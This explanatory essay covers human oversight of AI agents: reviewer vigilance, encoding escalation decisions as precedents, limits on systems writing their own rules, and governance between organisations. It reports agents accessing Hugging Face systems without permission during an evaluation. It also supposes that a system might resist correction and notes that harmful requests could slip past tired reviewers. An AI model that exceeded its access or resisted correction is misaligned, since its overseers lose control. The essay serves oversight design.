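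Green's objection applies less fully to a conflict such as the refund than to routine checking, where the reviewer's role is to catch an algorithm's errors. In the refund case, only a person has the authority to choose, even if that person often makes mistakes. But an adjudicator who approves without reading would still give the retailer a signature to point to when things go wrong. Green's demand for evidence beforehand therefore makes sense for adjudicators too, and the retailer can start to meet it by testing them.

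### Remedies and the evidence for them

A planted test case is an error that the company inserts into the queue to see whether the reviewer catches it. Software blocks the test action before it takes effect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends such tests alongside records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Planted tests have good support as a way to measure reviewers, since Anthropic's experiment was a large planted test and exposed a failure that approval rates alone could not have shown.

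The evidence that tests improve reviewers is weaker. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in their first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing their earlier results. Either the feedback or the extra practice could explain the gain, because no group went without feedback. Because alertness faded so quickly after a visible failure, an occasional test is unlikely to keep reviewers careful for the rest of the week.

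One test a day would use a thirtieth of a reviewer's time. After twenty days, a reviewer who had caught the error in 14 of 20 tests would have an estimated catch rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. This is precise enough to tell a working control from one that catches 14% of errors, but not to rank colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer can use for other purposes, and that people may learn to perform well only on what is measured. Tests also need a known answer. The retailer can check whether a reviewer notices that a record omits a legal deadline, but it can't mark a reviewer's choice between the fraud rule and the legal duty as right or wrong.

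A second reader helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and their misses are independent, the pair catches 25%. Reviewers who work under the same pressure and read the same summary tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. Pairing a person with the classifier added little in Anthropic's test, because the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier had let through. Reading all 100 cases twice would raise the retailer's staff from four to seven, so a second reading makes sense only for the most serious cases. The second reader should record a decision before seeing the first reader's, to avoid just agreeing with it.

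The case for capping a reviewer's workload rests partly on a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). It modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them dangerous. When the reviewer's capacity was 25 cases, escalating every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 64% of the actions let 42% through. An attacker could exploit this decline in reliability by hiding one harmful request among dozens of routine ones.

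Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. Anthropic's test supports that assumption and is the closest thing to a measurement of such a curve for agents' actions. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% at the start of a session to 5%. Because the share was already low at the start, a cap may keep the adjudicator's error rate in the cost rule for escalation from rising but still leave it high. A cap also needs a rule that cases above it wait or go to their fallback action, since approving them automatically would give the agents the same authority as raising the threshold.

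Rotation sends adjudicators back to routine cases, which they decide without help from the agents. Bainbridge's argument supports rotation, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend such practice regularly, but they cite no trial in which it improved the oversight of agents. An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers indirect support. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Skill in the underlying work seems to matter more than familiarity with the tool, which is a reason to protect that skill.

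Rotating reviewers onto routine cases leaves them less time for escalated ones. If each of the retailer's four reviewers spends half a day a week on routine cases, their capacity falls from 120 escalated cases a day to 108. With 100 arriving each day, they would be busy 93% of the time, up from 83%, and waiting times would rise steeply. The retailer would have to hire a fifth reviewer or accept the delay.

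Reviewers also need the authority and time to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that penalise scrutiny, and the commentary on Mondaq recommends supporting staff who stop an agent when something looks slightly wrong. Neither measures the effect. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so the figures don't show that five more minutes would have exposed the other defects. At the retailer, a reviewer whose bonus depends on closing 30 cases a day loses money by asking whether the card ending 4417 paid for the camera. Paying the same for a case that ends in a question would at least remove that penalty.

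## Turning human decisions into rules for later cases

The chief operating officer's approval covered only one payment. The composition contract still has the same gap, so the next time a customer with a flagged account returns goods and the law requires repayment that day, the governance layer will suspend that refund too. The retailer can avoid this by turning her decision into a precedent, a stored human decision that settles later cases of the same kind. Sempf calls such decisions case law, by analogy with the rulings that courts follow.

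The essay *Layered Boundary Evolution* centres its account of how governance matures on turning human decisions into rules. When the engine cannot resolve a conflict, it escalates it to a person, who decides it and encodes the decision as a rule. The rule records the pattern of facts it applies to, the resolution, the scope within which it holds, its precedence over other rules, and who made the decision. When a later case matches the pattern, the engine applies the resolution without asking anyone. The agents can then do more without review, although nobody has changed their own scopes.

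### Storing and applying a precedent

The administration tool in Sempf's implementation has four operations:

- encode, which stores a new precedent;
- list, which shows all the entries;
- verify, which tries an entry on a test case before it takes effect;
- revoke, which makes an entry inactive and records when this happened.

The engine reloads its rules every five minutes, so a revoked entry can remain in force for up to five minutes.

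The engine checks precedents first. If a precedent matches and permits the action, the engine then checks the action against the invariants, which always override precedents. *Human Agency at Machine Speed* lists the two invariants in the implementation: no irreversible action without an audit trail, and no widening of scope while facts are unconfirmed. For example, if the retailer's audit log fails, the engine will block a refund even when a precedent permits it. If no precedent matches, the scopes and contracts apply as before.

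Sempf does not say whether the engine's halt on unconfirmed facts also comes before the search for precedents. The halt should come first, because a precedent about refunds to the buyer's own card is safe to apply only once the payment system has confirmed the card.

Ranking precedents highly also creates a risk. If the engine checks a matching entry only against the invariants, an entry that omits the £5,000 limit would permit a £9,000 refund that the payments domain would have blocked. Whoever writes the precedent has to repeat every limit that should still apply, or the engine has to check the agent's scope as well.

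### Writing the refund decision as a precedent

Before writing a rule, the retailer asks the head of fraud why she refused. She explains that the buyer may already have disputed the purchase with the bank, in which case a refund could repay them twice. The chief operating officer had not considered this and adds a condition to cover it.

| Field | Too broad | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Payments permits a refund and fraud denies it | Payments permits a refund that the law requires today, and fraud denies it only because the account has a flag |
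| Resolution | Pay | Pay, but only to the card that paid for the order |
| Scope | All customer accounts | Goods confirmed in the warehouse, no open dispute with the bank, up to £5,000, one such refund per account in 30 days |
| Precedence | Above all fraud rules | Above the rule on flagged accounts, below every other fraud rule |
| Decided by | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer |
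| Reason | None given | Somebody who has taken over an account gains nothing from a refund to the buyer's card |
| Review | None | After six months, or when the law, the fraud rule or the refund process changes |

The last two rows go beyond the fields Sempf lists. Under the broad version, a thief could take over an account, add a new card and collect the refund for a laptop the real customer had returned. An entry that named the card ending 4417 would be too narrow, because it would hardly ever apply again.

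Both versions give the right answer for Tuesday's refund, so running the verify operation on that case alone would not distinguish them. The retailer also needs test cases that the precedent should not cover, such as the same refund to a card added on Monday. It should also rerun earlier decisions to check that the new entry does not change their outcomes.

Lawyers distinguish a case's holding, which gives the rule for later cases, from its facts, which show how the rule applies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper comparing legal reasoning with methods for training AI systems, draws on this distinction. In the retailer's case, the table row on the pattern is part of the holding and the changed password is one of the facts. Linking the precedent to the original escalation record would let a later reader see both.

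People may judge an action better when they set a rule than when a prompt interrupts them. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, the few "allow" and "never" rules that participants set covered 46 overreaching actions and blocked 31 of them (67%). At a prompt, the same participants refused only a third. But the people who set these rules may have been more cautious to begin with, and ten of the 16 "never" rules concerned private data, where every action in the experiment was overreaching.

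### Whether escalations shrink

Sempf expects fewer cases to reach people as precedents accumulate, writing in *The Escalation Trap* that "The 1% is a shrinking frontier". Whether that is true depends on how quickly new kinds of conflict appear.

Suppose five new kinds appear each month between the retailer's payments and fraud domains. Each causes eight escalations a month until a precedent covers it, and encoding takes half a month. Each kind therefore reaches a person about four times, and the five kinds together produce about 20 escalations a month. In general, with $n$ new kinds a month, $r$ escalations a month from each and a delay of $d$ months,

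$$E = n \times r \times d = 5 \times 8 \times 0.5 = 20.$$

The formula does not include the number of existing precedents, so after ten years the retailer would have about 600 precedents and still have 20 escalations a month.

| Change to the example | Escalations a month |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Encoding takes a quarter of a month | 10 |
| Encoding takes two months | 80 |
| Ten new kinds of conflict appear each month | 40 |

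Precedents are still well worth having. Without them, every kind of conflict would keep producing cases, and after a year the retailer would have 60 kinds of conflict and 480 escalations a month. Early results could also make Sempf's claim look stronger than it is. If the agents started with 30 kinds of unresolved conflict, escalations would begin at 240 a month and fall steeply while people worked through that backlog. Anyone extrapolating from those first months would expect escalations to reach zero, but they would level off at about 20 a month.

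In *Human Agency at Machine Speed*, Sempf says that encoded resolutions, or precedents, accumulate faster than new escalations arise. But in this example, the retailer adds five precedents a month and receives 20 escalations. Even if we count kinds of conflict instead of cases, precedents can accumulate faster than new kinds arise only while there is a backlog, because each precedent is based on a kind of conflict that has already been escalated to someone.

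The estimate of 20 assumes that every precedent settles every later case of its kind. If one in ten of those cases is escalated anyway, each kind with a precedent still produces 0.8 escalations a month, which adds about 48 a month after one year and 96 after two. Escalations would then rise with the number of precedents. Reviewing precedents also takes time: if the retailer reviewed each one yearly, it would do about five reviews a month after the first year and 15 after the third.

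Some conflicts are also too rare to justify a precedent. If writing and testing a precedent takes two hours and deciding a case takes 12 minutes, the precedent has to settle ten cases before it saves any time. That takes five or six weeks for a conflict that comes up eight times a month, but ten years for one that comes up once a year.

Sempf gives no figures for the decline, and no organisation appears to have published a count of its agents' escalations over time alongside the number of precedents it had encoded. The nearest evidence comes from expert systems, an older kind of software. Ripple-Down Rules is a method for building an expert system while people are already using it, in which an expert adds a correcting rule when the system handles a case wrongly. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) examined several years of activity logs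 from Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that offers the method. Experts went on adding rules for years, and could add them very quickly however large or old the system was.

The speed supports Sempf, since escalations stay low when decisions are quickly turned into rules. Rules continued to be added, which fits a steady level of escalations better than a decline to zero. However, the logs record new rules, not escalations, and some of those rules may have extended the systems to new tasks.

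### How precedents go wrong

Suppose the retailer encodes the better version of the refund precedent in October and starts letting customers redirect a pending refund to store credit in February. Somebody who has taken over an account can now send the money to the buyer's card, redirect it and spend it. The precedent still matches these cases and still permits payment, although the reason for it no longer holds. Sempf calls this inherited permission: a judgement was valid when somebody made it, and the system assumes that it stays valid. He proposes four questions for each entry:

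- Is the authority that mandated it still active?
- Is the chain of delegation behind it still valid?
- Do the conditions under which somebody encoded it still hold?
- Has a later resolution superseded it?

Software can answer three of these questions from its own records. The question about conditions is harder because the engine can check only the conditions that somebody wrote down, and in October nobody had a reason to write that customers cannot redirect refunds. The entry should therefore include the reason for the decision. An engineer who reads that a thief "gains nothing" from such a refund can see that the store-credit feature changes this, but could not tell from the pattern alone.

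*Layered Boundary Evolution* lists three mechanisms for outdated entries that Sempf's implementation still lacks:

- **Review dates.** After a set time, an entry goes to a person instead of staying in force indefinitely. The software already stores the date of encoding, so this needs little more than a search for old entries.
- **Reviews prompted by operating data.** The same kind of conflict may keep escalating despite an active precedent, which suggests that the entry is too narrow or its conditions have changed.
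- **Reviews after a change of authority rules.** When somebody changes a scope, people review every precedent that refers to it.

Until these exist, someone has to notice an outdated precedent and revoke it by hand. Sempf's example of a warning sign would also miss the more dangerous mistake, a precedent so broad that it settles cases without anyone seeing them, because it is overly narrow precedents that produce more escalations. To find overly broad ones, the retailer has to look at outcomes, such as how often a refund paid under the precedent leads to a fraud report. Sempf mentions outcome measures and audits elsewhere, and they are needed even when escalations are few.

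Precedents can also contradict each other. In December, the head of fraud might encode a rule against any payment within 48 hours of a password change. A legally required refund to a flagged account with a new password would then match both her precedent and the chief operating officer's. Sempf's precedence field settles the conflict if one entry ranks higher, but people who want their own rules to prevail can give them high ranks. He does not say what happens when the ranks are equal. Yan's software applies the most restrictive matching rule, which in this case would break the law on repayment. Escalating a tie would be better, and checking new entries for overlap with existing ones would reveal many of these conflicts before they affect a customer.

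Ripple-Down Rules requires each correction to preserve what the system already gets right, as *Paul Compton's home page* explains. Researchers have also put such rules around other software, so that the software's conclusion stands unless a rule gives a different one for that case. In much the same way, the result of a composition contract stands unless a precedent gives a different one for that case.

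Some precedents fail because the original case was unusual. The £4,800 refund involved a confirmed card, a returned camera and an officer with 38 minutes to spare. Someone turning that decision into a rule may not know which of these facts mattered. Yan cites a test, run with simulated users, in which an assistant called Janus turned single permission decisions into broader rules. A rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one.

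Courts in some countries give precedents authority only after a long series of similar decisions, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites a 1929 argument that this may be better than following a single ruling. The retailer could likewise wait another half a month to collect about four more decisions on each kind of conflict. This would guard against odd cases but double the escalations in the example from 20 to 40 a month.

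Another safeguard is to pair each precise rule with a broader standard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for writing legal limits on AI agents, recommends escalating an act before the agent carries it out if the act satisfies the rule but is inconsistent with the standard. For the refund, the standard could be that no payment may benefit anyone except the buyer. This would catch the store-credit trick if a person or a language model recognised that the trick violated the standard. A model can misjudge this, but if the retailer uses its judgement only to escalate, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review and a miss leaves the retailer no worse off than without the standard.

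*Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* addresses a related aim, getting expert systems to recognise a case beyond their competence and ask for help. The retailer could store the cases behind each precedent and escalate any new case that differs from all of them in an important way, such as the first refund to a card issued abroad.

Even a carefully worded precedent works only if software correctly recognises what kind of case it has. Yan had a language model label software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4%. Sending low-confidence labels to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the wrongful stops to 7%. Yan deliberately chose difficult tools, so error rates may be lower in ordinary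 cases.

### Changing the authority rules themselves

A precedent operates within the retailer's existing scopes, contracts and invariants. When the retailer adds an agent, merges two departments or raises a refund limit, it changes those rules. Sempf treats such changes as a separate process with stricter conditions, because a person or system that can change the rules could remove the limits on its own power.

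Precedents can gradually have the same effect. If the retailer encodes twelve precedents, each allowing a different legal deadline to override the fraud flag, it has in practice given payments priority on legal deadlines without amending the contract. Somebody with authority over both domains should then rewrite the contract and revoke the twelve precedents.

Sempf argues that the power to change authority rules must itself have a written scope that states which rules its holder may change, to whom the holder may delegate the power, and when it expires. People have to design the first set of rules, since no earlier rules exist to authorise them. He draws on national constitutions for the rest. An amendment to the US Constitution needs far more support than an ordinary law, and the German Basic Law does not allow some provisions, such as the protection of human dignity, to be amended. A retailer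 could let a domain's owner encode precedents within that domain, require both domain owners to agree to a new contract, and allow nobody to remove the invariant on audit trails.

Software prepares a proposed change in an inactive copy of the rules while the current rules stay in force, much as an Android phone installs an update alongside the running system. The engine checks the copy against the invariants, then either adopts all of it or discards it. Any change must also meet four conditions:

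- **No expansion under uncertainty.** While relevant facts are unconfirmed, a change may narrow an agent's authority but not widen it.
- **Independent authorisation.** Whoever authorises the change must be separate from whoever's scope it changes. An agent cannot raise its own refund limit, and by the same principle the board, not the chief operating officer, should approve an extension of her power to waive fraud rules.
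- **Stable rules during a decision.** The rules must not change while an agent is reasoning about an action.
- **A record of the change.** It must show who authorised the change, what they changed, what the rules were before, and which authority permitted it.

The stability condition is hard to reconcile with an engine that reloads its rules every five minutes. Sempf accepts that the reload interval limits how long the rules stay stable, so an agent that plans for twenty minutes could start under one set of rules and finish under another. If the engine checks the action again just before execution, the main drawback is that the agent's planning may be wasted.

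These conditions control who changes the rules and how, but not whether the change is sensible. If the board raised the refund limit from £5,000 to £500,000, with all facts confirmed and a full record, the change would meet all four conditions and break neither invariant. Somebody still has to check what the new limit would allow. Running the past year's refused refunds against the proposed rules would show which ones the agents would have paid.

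### Whether a system may write its own precedents

If people take half a month to turn each decision into a rule, a system that did it immediately could prevent most of the 20 monthly escalations. It could also be more consistent, because software can search every past decision in seconds, whereas three adjudicators may decide similar refunds differently without consulting each other.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system could learn its approval thresholds from what users do. If a user always approves web searches, the system starts approving them automatically. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a more cautious system, which reduces interruptions in routine cases by predicting users' decisions about access to their data. It asks the user when its confidence is low, and the user can revoke permissions and correct mistakes.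 The study found that users' decisions depended heavily on context, and that users became much less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. A rule learned before a mistake may therefore grant permissions that users would now refuse.

Past approvals are also weak evidence if reviewers miss most errors. Suppose the retailer's system began approving a kind of action automatically after reviewers had approved it ten times in a row. If reviewers refused 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, a harmful kind of action would get ten straight approvals 23% of the time, since $0.864^{10}$ is about 0.23. If they refused only 5%, as the testers did late in their sessions, it would do so 60% of the time. Learning from refusals is less risky, because a system that learns to ask more often gains no authority.

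*When the Governor Is Autonomous* describes three degrees to which a system may write its own rules. It may detect that people always decide one kind of conflict the same way and propose a precedent. It may recommend wider or narrower scopes from its operating records. Or it may decide escalated cases and encode the results itself, which means it approves increases in its own authority. Sempf considers the first two inevitable and the last a consequence of their success. But a retailer can accept a system's proposals for years without giving it permission to save them itself.

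His own implementation requires a human to run the encode command each time and has no command for automatic promotion. This protects the retailer only if its agents cannot run the encode command with an employee's credentials.

*H5 — Constitutional Self-Alignment*, a published design pattern, takes the middle position. An agent may propose changes to its operating principles, but a person must approve each one, and no proposal may cross a fixed outer boundary. Sempf replies that a person who approves every proposal unchanged is only ratifying the system's judgement. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the software present the evidence first. The chief operating officer would see that people had paid six of eight similar refunds and refused two, with the reasons for each, and would write her own resolution before seeing the software's proposed rule.

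In *The Autonomous Governor*, Sempf considers three ways to let a system go further and rejects them all:

| Proposal | Sempf's objection |
|---|---|
| People delegate to the system the authority to write governance rules | Delegated authority comes from the existing framework, so it cannot include the founding power to create or remake that framework |
| A second system approves the first one's proposals | Somebody then has to govern the second system, and so on until the chain ends with a person |
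| Designers build the system to accept correction | A system that makes complex judgements about authority may develop something like preferences, and so a reason to resist |

The objection to delegation is convincing for changes to invariants but much weaker for precedents. By Sempf's own account, a precedent leaves the framework unchanged. The chief operating officer may encode a precedent even though, like the system, she has no founding power, since her authority comes from the board. The narrower principle that nobody should approve an extension of their own authority does count against the system.

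The chain of supervising systems may also end sooner than Sempf suggests. He says that it can end with a checker small enough for people to verify. A short program could confirm that a proposed precedent is limited to refunds under £50, made to the original card and within a monthly total that the board has set. It could not check whether the precedent was wise, but the board would already have limited how much a mistake could cost.

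Sempf sets four criteria for any better answer. The system that proposes a change must be separate from the one whose scope changes. Its authority to propose must have an identifiable source, and any preferences it has developed must be visible. The fourth criterion, offered tentatively, is that a human veto may have to be beyond amendment, however capable the system becomes. A retailer that let software encode small refund precedents within limits set by the board would meet the requirement for an identifiable source of authority and could keep the veto, but it would still need separate systems for writing precedents and for acting on them.

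Systems might also displace people without writing any rules. Sempf observes that if precedents covered every kind of conflict, nothing would reach an adjudicator, and people would have authority in name only. That would require new kinds of conflict to stop appearing, and the logs of Ripple-Down Rules give little reason to expect this. In the retailer's case, people would still decide about 20 cases a month. All of these would be new, and people would have fewer routine cases to keep them in practice.

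## Conflicts between agents of different organisations

The conflict over the £4,800 refund ended because the chief operating officer had authority over both of the retailer's domains. Suppose the returned camera turns out to be faulty, and the retailer's returns agent tries to send it back to the manufacturer for a credit of £3,600, the price the retailer paid. The manufacturer has its own agents, rules and governance layer. Neither company's rules bind the other, and no manager can give orders to both. A court could, but a case would take too long and cost too much for one camera.

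Checking an agent's authority also becomes harder. The retailer's engine can trace its own agents' permissions back to the people who granted them, but it has no record of who granted the manufacturer's agent a permission or whether they had the right to. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, warn that a credential often includes only part of the authority behind it. For example, the returns agent's credential might permit it to send back cameras without specifying that they must be faulty. Bucci and Lu want the conditions to travel with the permission, and the receiving system to refuse an action whose authority it can't verify. They add that a company may revoke a permission just as somebody acts on it, so the two companies should agree beforehand whether such an action stands.

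### Three tiers of rules

Sempf proposes three tiers of rules for this situation in Architecting Autonomy's *Cross-Domain Governance*. He rejects a single authority over everyone because independent companies would not accept one. He also rejects leaving agents to negotiate who has authority, because the outcome would then depend on how they interpret each other's claims.

| Tier | Who agrees to it | Contents |
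|---|---|---|
| Shared invariants | All the organisations taking part | A few conditions that no action may break |
| Each organisation's own rules | That organisation | Its scopes, internal contracts and invariants |
| Contracts between pairs | The two organisations | How to combine their decisions, which conditions apply between them, and where deadlocks go |

Sempf suggests using the two invariants in his own implementation, on audit trails and unconfirmed facts, as the shared ones. Neither is specific to one kind of business, so a retailer and a camera maker could both accept them.

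An engine first checks the contract between the two companies. If the contract has no entry for the action, the engine checks its own organisation's rules. It always checks the shared invariants last, and these override everything else. Sempf states elsewhere that a contract may only restrict what each side already permits, so an engine has to check its own organisation's rules even when the contract has an entry. If it followed the order literally, a contract could permit something that the retailer's rules forbid.

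Both sides must permit the action, which is conjunction again. The retailer's engine checks the action on its way out, and the manufacturer's engine checks it on its way in. Each issues a finding that gives its decision, the reason, the scope and contract it evaluated, and a reference number that both companies use for the case. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of actions that the two companies' own rules permit, $C$ the set their contract permits and $G$ the set that satisfies the shared invariants, the agents can carry out only the actions in

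$$P = A \cap B \cap C \cap G.$$

Each further set can only make $P$ smaller or leave it unchanged. Sempf accepts that one badly configured engine can therefore block all business between two companies. Smaller faults also add up. If each engine wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate actions, independently of the others, a legitimate action that needs approval from five companies is wrongly refused about 5% of the time.

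Instead of requiring both companies to permit an action, a contract may give one side priority or make one side's permission enough. Either rule would allow an action that one company had denied, which contradicts Sempf's principle that crossing a boundary can only reduce authority. There is no contradiction if the company that gives way has first written the exception into its own rules.

Sempf also claims that, with the tiers, ten agents in three organisations would need only a handful of contracts, instead of one for each of the 45 pairs of agents. Most of that reduction comes from writing contracts between organisations instead of between agents, since three organisations form only three pairs. He expects to need contracts only where the organisations' own rules leave a gap, but engines in his design refuse by default any outside agent whose organisation has no contract with theirs. A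 retailer with 200 suppliers would therefore need 200 contracts, although most could follow one template.

### A deadlock in which both sides are right

The manufacturer accepts faulty cameras for 14 days after a customer returns them. Both companies take ordinary precautions against fraud. The retailer's returns agent may not release stock worth more than £1,000 until the recipient has confirmed the credit, and the manufacturer's credit agent may not issue a credit until the goods have arrived.

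| Proposed action | Retailer's engine | Manufacturer's engine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship the camera | Deny: no confirmed credit | Permit | Blocked |
| Issue the £3,600 credit | Permit | Deny: camera has not arrived | Blocked |

The camera stays in the warehouse even though neither agent has exceeded its scope and neither engine has made a mistake. More facts would not help, because both companies already know the relevant ones. Each company is refusing because the other has not yet acted. A program that read both findings could detect this deadlock but would have no authority to break it.

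Either company could end the deadlock by waiving its own rule. The retailer's chief operating officer can let the camera ship before the credit is issued, and the manufacturer's finance director can issue the credit before the camera ships, but neither can make the other go first. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 2% chance that the manufacturer will keep the camera and refuse the credit. Shipping first is then worth £3,528 to the retailer on average (98% of £3,600). If the 14 days run out, it has only a broken camera worth perhaps £400 for parts. The manufacturer loses nothing by waiting, so the retailer will probably give way. Requiring both sides to permit an action favours the side that loses less if nothing happens.

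A contract can prevent this deadlock by fixing the order of the steps. For example, the carrier's scan when it collects the camera could trigger a provisional credit, which the manufacturer could reverse if it inspected the camera and found no fault. Sempf requires every contract to include an escalation path for deadlocks, but he does not specify where it should lead. Each company could name someone with the power to waive the relevant rule. If those two people did not agree within two days, the case would go to an outside arbitrator whom both companies had accepted when they signed the contract.

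Two companies can also disagree when both their engines permit an action. For example, the retailer may ship expecting the credit within 7 days, while the manufacturer's rules allow 60. Both engines permit the shipment, and the companies discover the difference a week later. Sempf would apply the more restrictive interpretation. That works for limits, since £3,000 is stricter than £5,000, but a shorter payment period is stricter for the manufacturer and a longer one is stricter for the retailer, so the contract has to state the number of days.

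### Two limits of the design

Each organisation enforces the shared invariants on itself, and Sempf admits that outsiders can't detect when one has loaded weaker invariants. If the manufacturer's audit log has been broken for a month, its engine may still issue findings in the correct format. The retailer can read that the manufacturer permitted a credit and why, but it can't tell whether the decision followed the manufacturer's rules.

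This also undermines his claim that companies could replace audits, security tests and certificates of compliance with the structure he describes. The structure makes each side's decisions readable, which is useful when something goes wrong, but the retailer would still need an auditor, or a right to inspect the manufacturer's logs, to know that the findings were accurate.

The other limit is that the design can only refuse interactions with organisations that have no such governance. The retailer's engine would find no contract and no matching finding from the other side, so it would refuse by default. This would cut the retailer off from every supplier that has not adopted a compatible system. The retailer could have people handle those suppliers, but the queue would be longer. The default also gives no protection against an agent that gets in without asking permission.

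### Arbitration by outsiders

An arbitrator whom both companies accepted in advance can take the place of a common superior. *ADRP*, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026), proposes a way for agents' owners to use one. Ben Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, the company that would publish the list of arbitrators. His protocol is an individual draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the Internet's main standards body, and no IETF group has adopted it. Stone intended the first version, in April 2026, to become a standard, but the September revision is only informational and expires in March 2027. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), an earlier individual draft, proposed a similar system and expired in April 2026.

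Stone divides disputes into two classes because proving what an agent did is different from proving that it did what somebody wanted. A signed log can prove that an agent booked a hotel room on a certain date, but not that it was the right hotel.

| Software settles from the records | Arbitrators decide |
|---|---|
| Somebody has altered the log, or a signature is invalid | The work fails the acceptance criteria in the order |
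| The agent acted outside the order | The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory |
| The agent's permission had expired, or its owner had revoked it | The work was late (software can settle this if the order gives a deadline) |
| The timestamps are out of order | The work meets the criteria but is useless for its purpose |
| Outside data contradicts the log | |

The last kind of dispute in the left-hand column may not belong there. If the carrier's data shows a camera arrived and the manufacturer's log shows it didn't, software can detect that the records disagree but can't determine which one is true.

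Only principals, Stone's term for the people or organisations behind the agents, may file a dispute. An agent can raise a flag, but the flag expires unless the agent's principal acts on it. Before an agent starts trading, its principal signs a document that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The arbitrators' authority rests on this prior consent. Each side signs its own document, and if the two don't match, the first dispute will be over whose terms apply. Stone first presented the document as making rulings enforceable under US arbitration law, but concedes in the revision that enforceability depends on the jurisdiction and the facts.

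Transactions fall into three tiers. In the lowest, payment is immediate and final, so there are no disputes. In the other two, the buyer's money stays in escrow, an account that neither side controls, until any dispute ends.

| | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Up to $1,000 | Any |
| Time to file a dispute | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the value, from $50 to $1,000 |
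| Arbitrators | AI panel | Human panel, with optional legal review |
| Time to rule | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

A verifiable random draw picks the arbitrators, so neither side can choose them. This helps less if one operator supplies much of the pool. If an operator controlled 40% of a large pool, a panel of five would include at least three of its arbitrators about 32% of the time and at least four about 9% of the time. Stone's requirement of four votes out of five to override the log therefore gives real protection, although he also appears to allow a first panel of only three. An appeal goes to a new panel of five, costs one and a half times the original fee, and is final.

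The winner gets the filing fee back, and the arbitrators earn 2% of the transaction's value. On a $3,600 transaction, five arbitrators would share $72, so each would earn $14.40 for reading the evidence and ruling within a day. That is unlikely to be enough pay for careful work.

In Stone's worked example, a small business asks its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without naming the state. The agent books one in Maine, but the business wanted Oregon. The panel returns $175 to the business, gives the hotel $75, and refunds half of the $25 filing fee, so the business loses $87.50. The hotel's larger loss is hard to justify, because it supplied the room as booked and the business's order and agent caused the mistake. The protocol has no ruling that would make the agent's operator pay.

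Every ruling enters a precedent store. Sempf's engine applies precedents automatically, but Stone's arbitrators must look up earlier rulings on similar orders and either cite them or explain why the new case differs. This makes arbitrators less likely to repeat a bad ruling unnoticed. The store indexes orders by a hash, a short code computed from the template's text. Changing one word produces a different hash, so a search by hash finds only identical templates. Stone postpones the search for similar templates to a later version, so arbitrators would have to browse by type of claim until then.

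The draft has other gaps. An order can mark a check as needing human review, but this sends a dispute to the middle tier, where the arbitrators are AI systems. It is also unclear what happens when the arbitrators miss a deadline. In the first version, the buyer automatically got a refund. In the revision, Stone recommends holding the money and appointing another panel, because an attacker could otherwise win a refund by keeping the arbitrators from ruling. But the revision's table of parameters still lists the automatic refund.

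To support his case, Stone claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, concern ambiguous specifications, and that platforms such as eBay and Upwork settle between 60% and 95% of disputes automatically. Neither figure has a traceable source. Stone cites the Kleros home page, a description of Upwork's dispute process, and nothing for eBay. In the acknowledgements, he credits the 40% to "Archaeologist", apparently one of the AI agents in a brainstorming session he ran in April 2026. These figures are too unreliable for estimating how many arbitrators a system needs. Stone himself calls for a 90-day trial before release, with a target of settling at least 60% of disputes automatically.

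The protocol could not resolve the deadlock over the camera, because it allows disputes only after delivery and the camera never leaves the warehouse. Its escrow might have prevented the deadlock, since the retailer could safely ship the camera once the manufacturer had paid £3,600 into an account it could not withdraw from. Stone currently limits the protocol to transactions between businesses within the United States, so a British retailer could not use it.

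### How notice passes between organisations

Contracts and arbitrators help only organisations that know they are dealing with each other. In two events in 2026, agents gained access to another organisation's systems without permission. Both events show how long it can take for notice to reach the people who need it, although neither was a conflict between two agents acting within their authority.

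Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and data. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not who was responsible. It promised to contact affected parties directly. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026), the developer of ChatGPT, publicly identified its own models as responsible. OpenAI's later technical report gives most of the dates in between.

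| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | OpenAI's agents gain access to parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal evaluation |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own models, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of a link and informs Hugging Face |
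| 21 | OpenAI announces its models' involvement |

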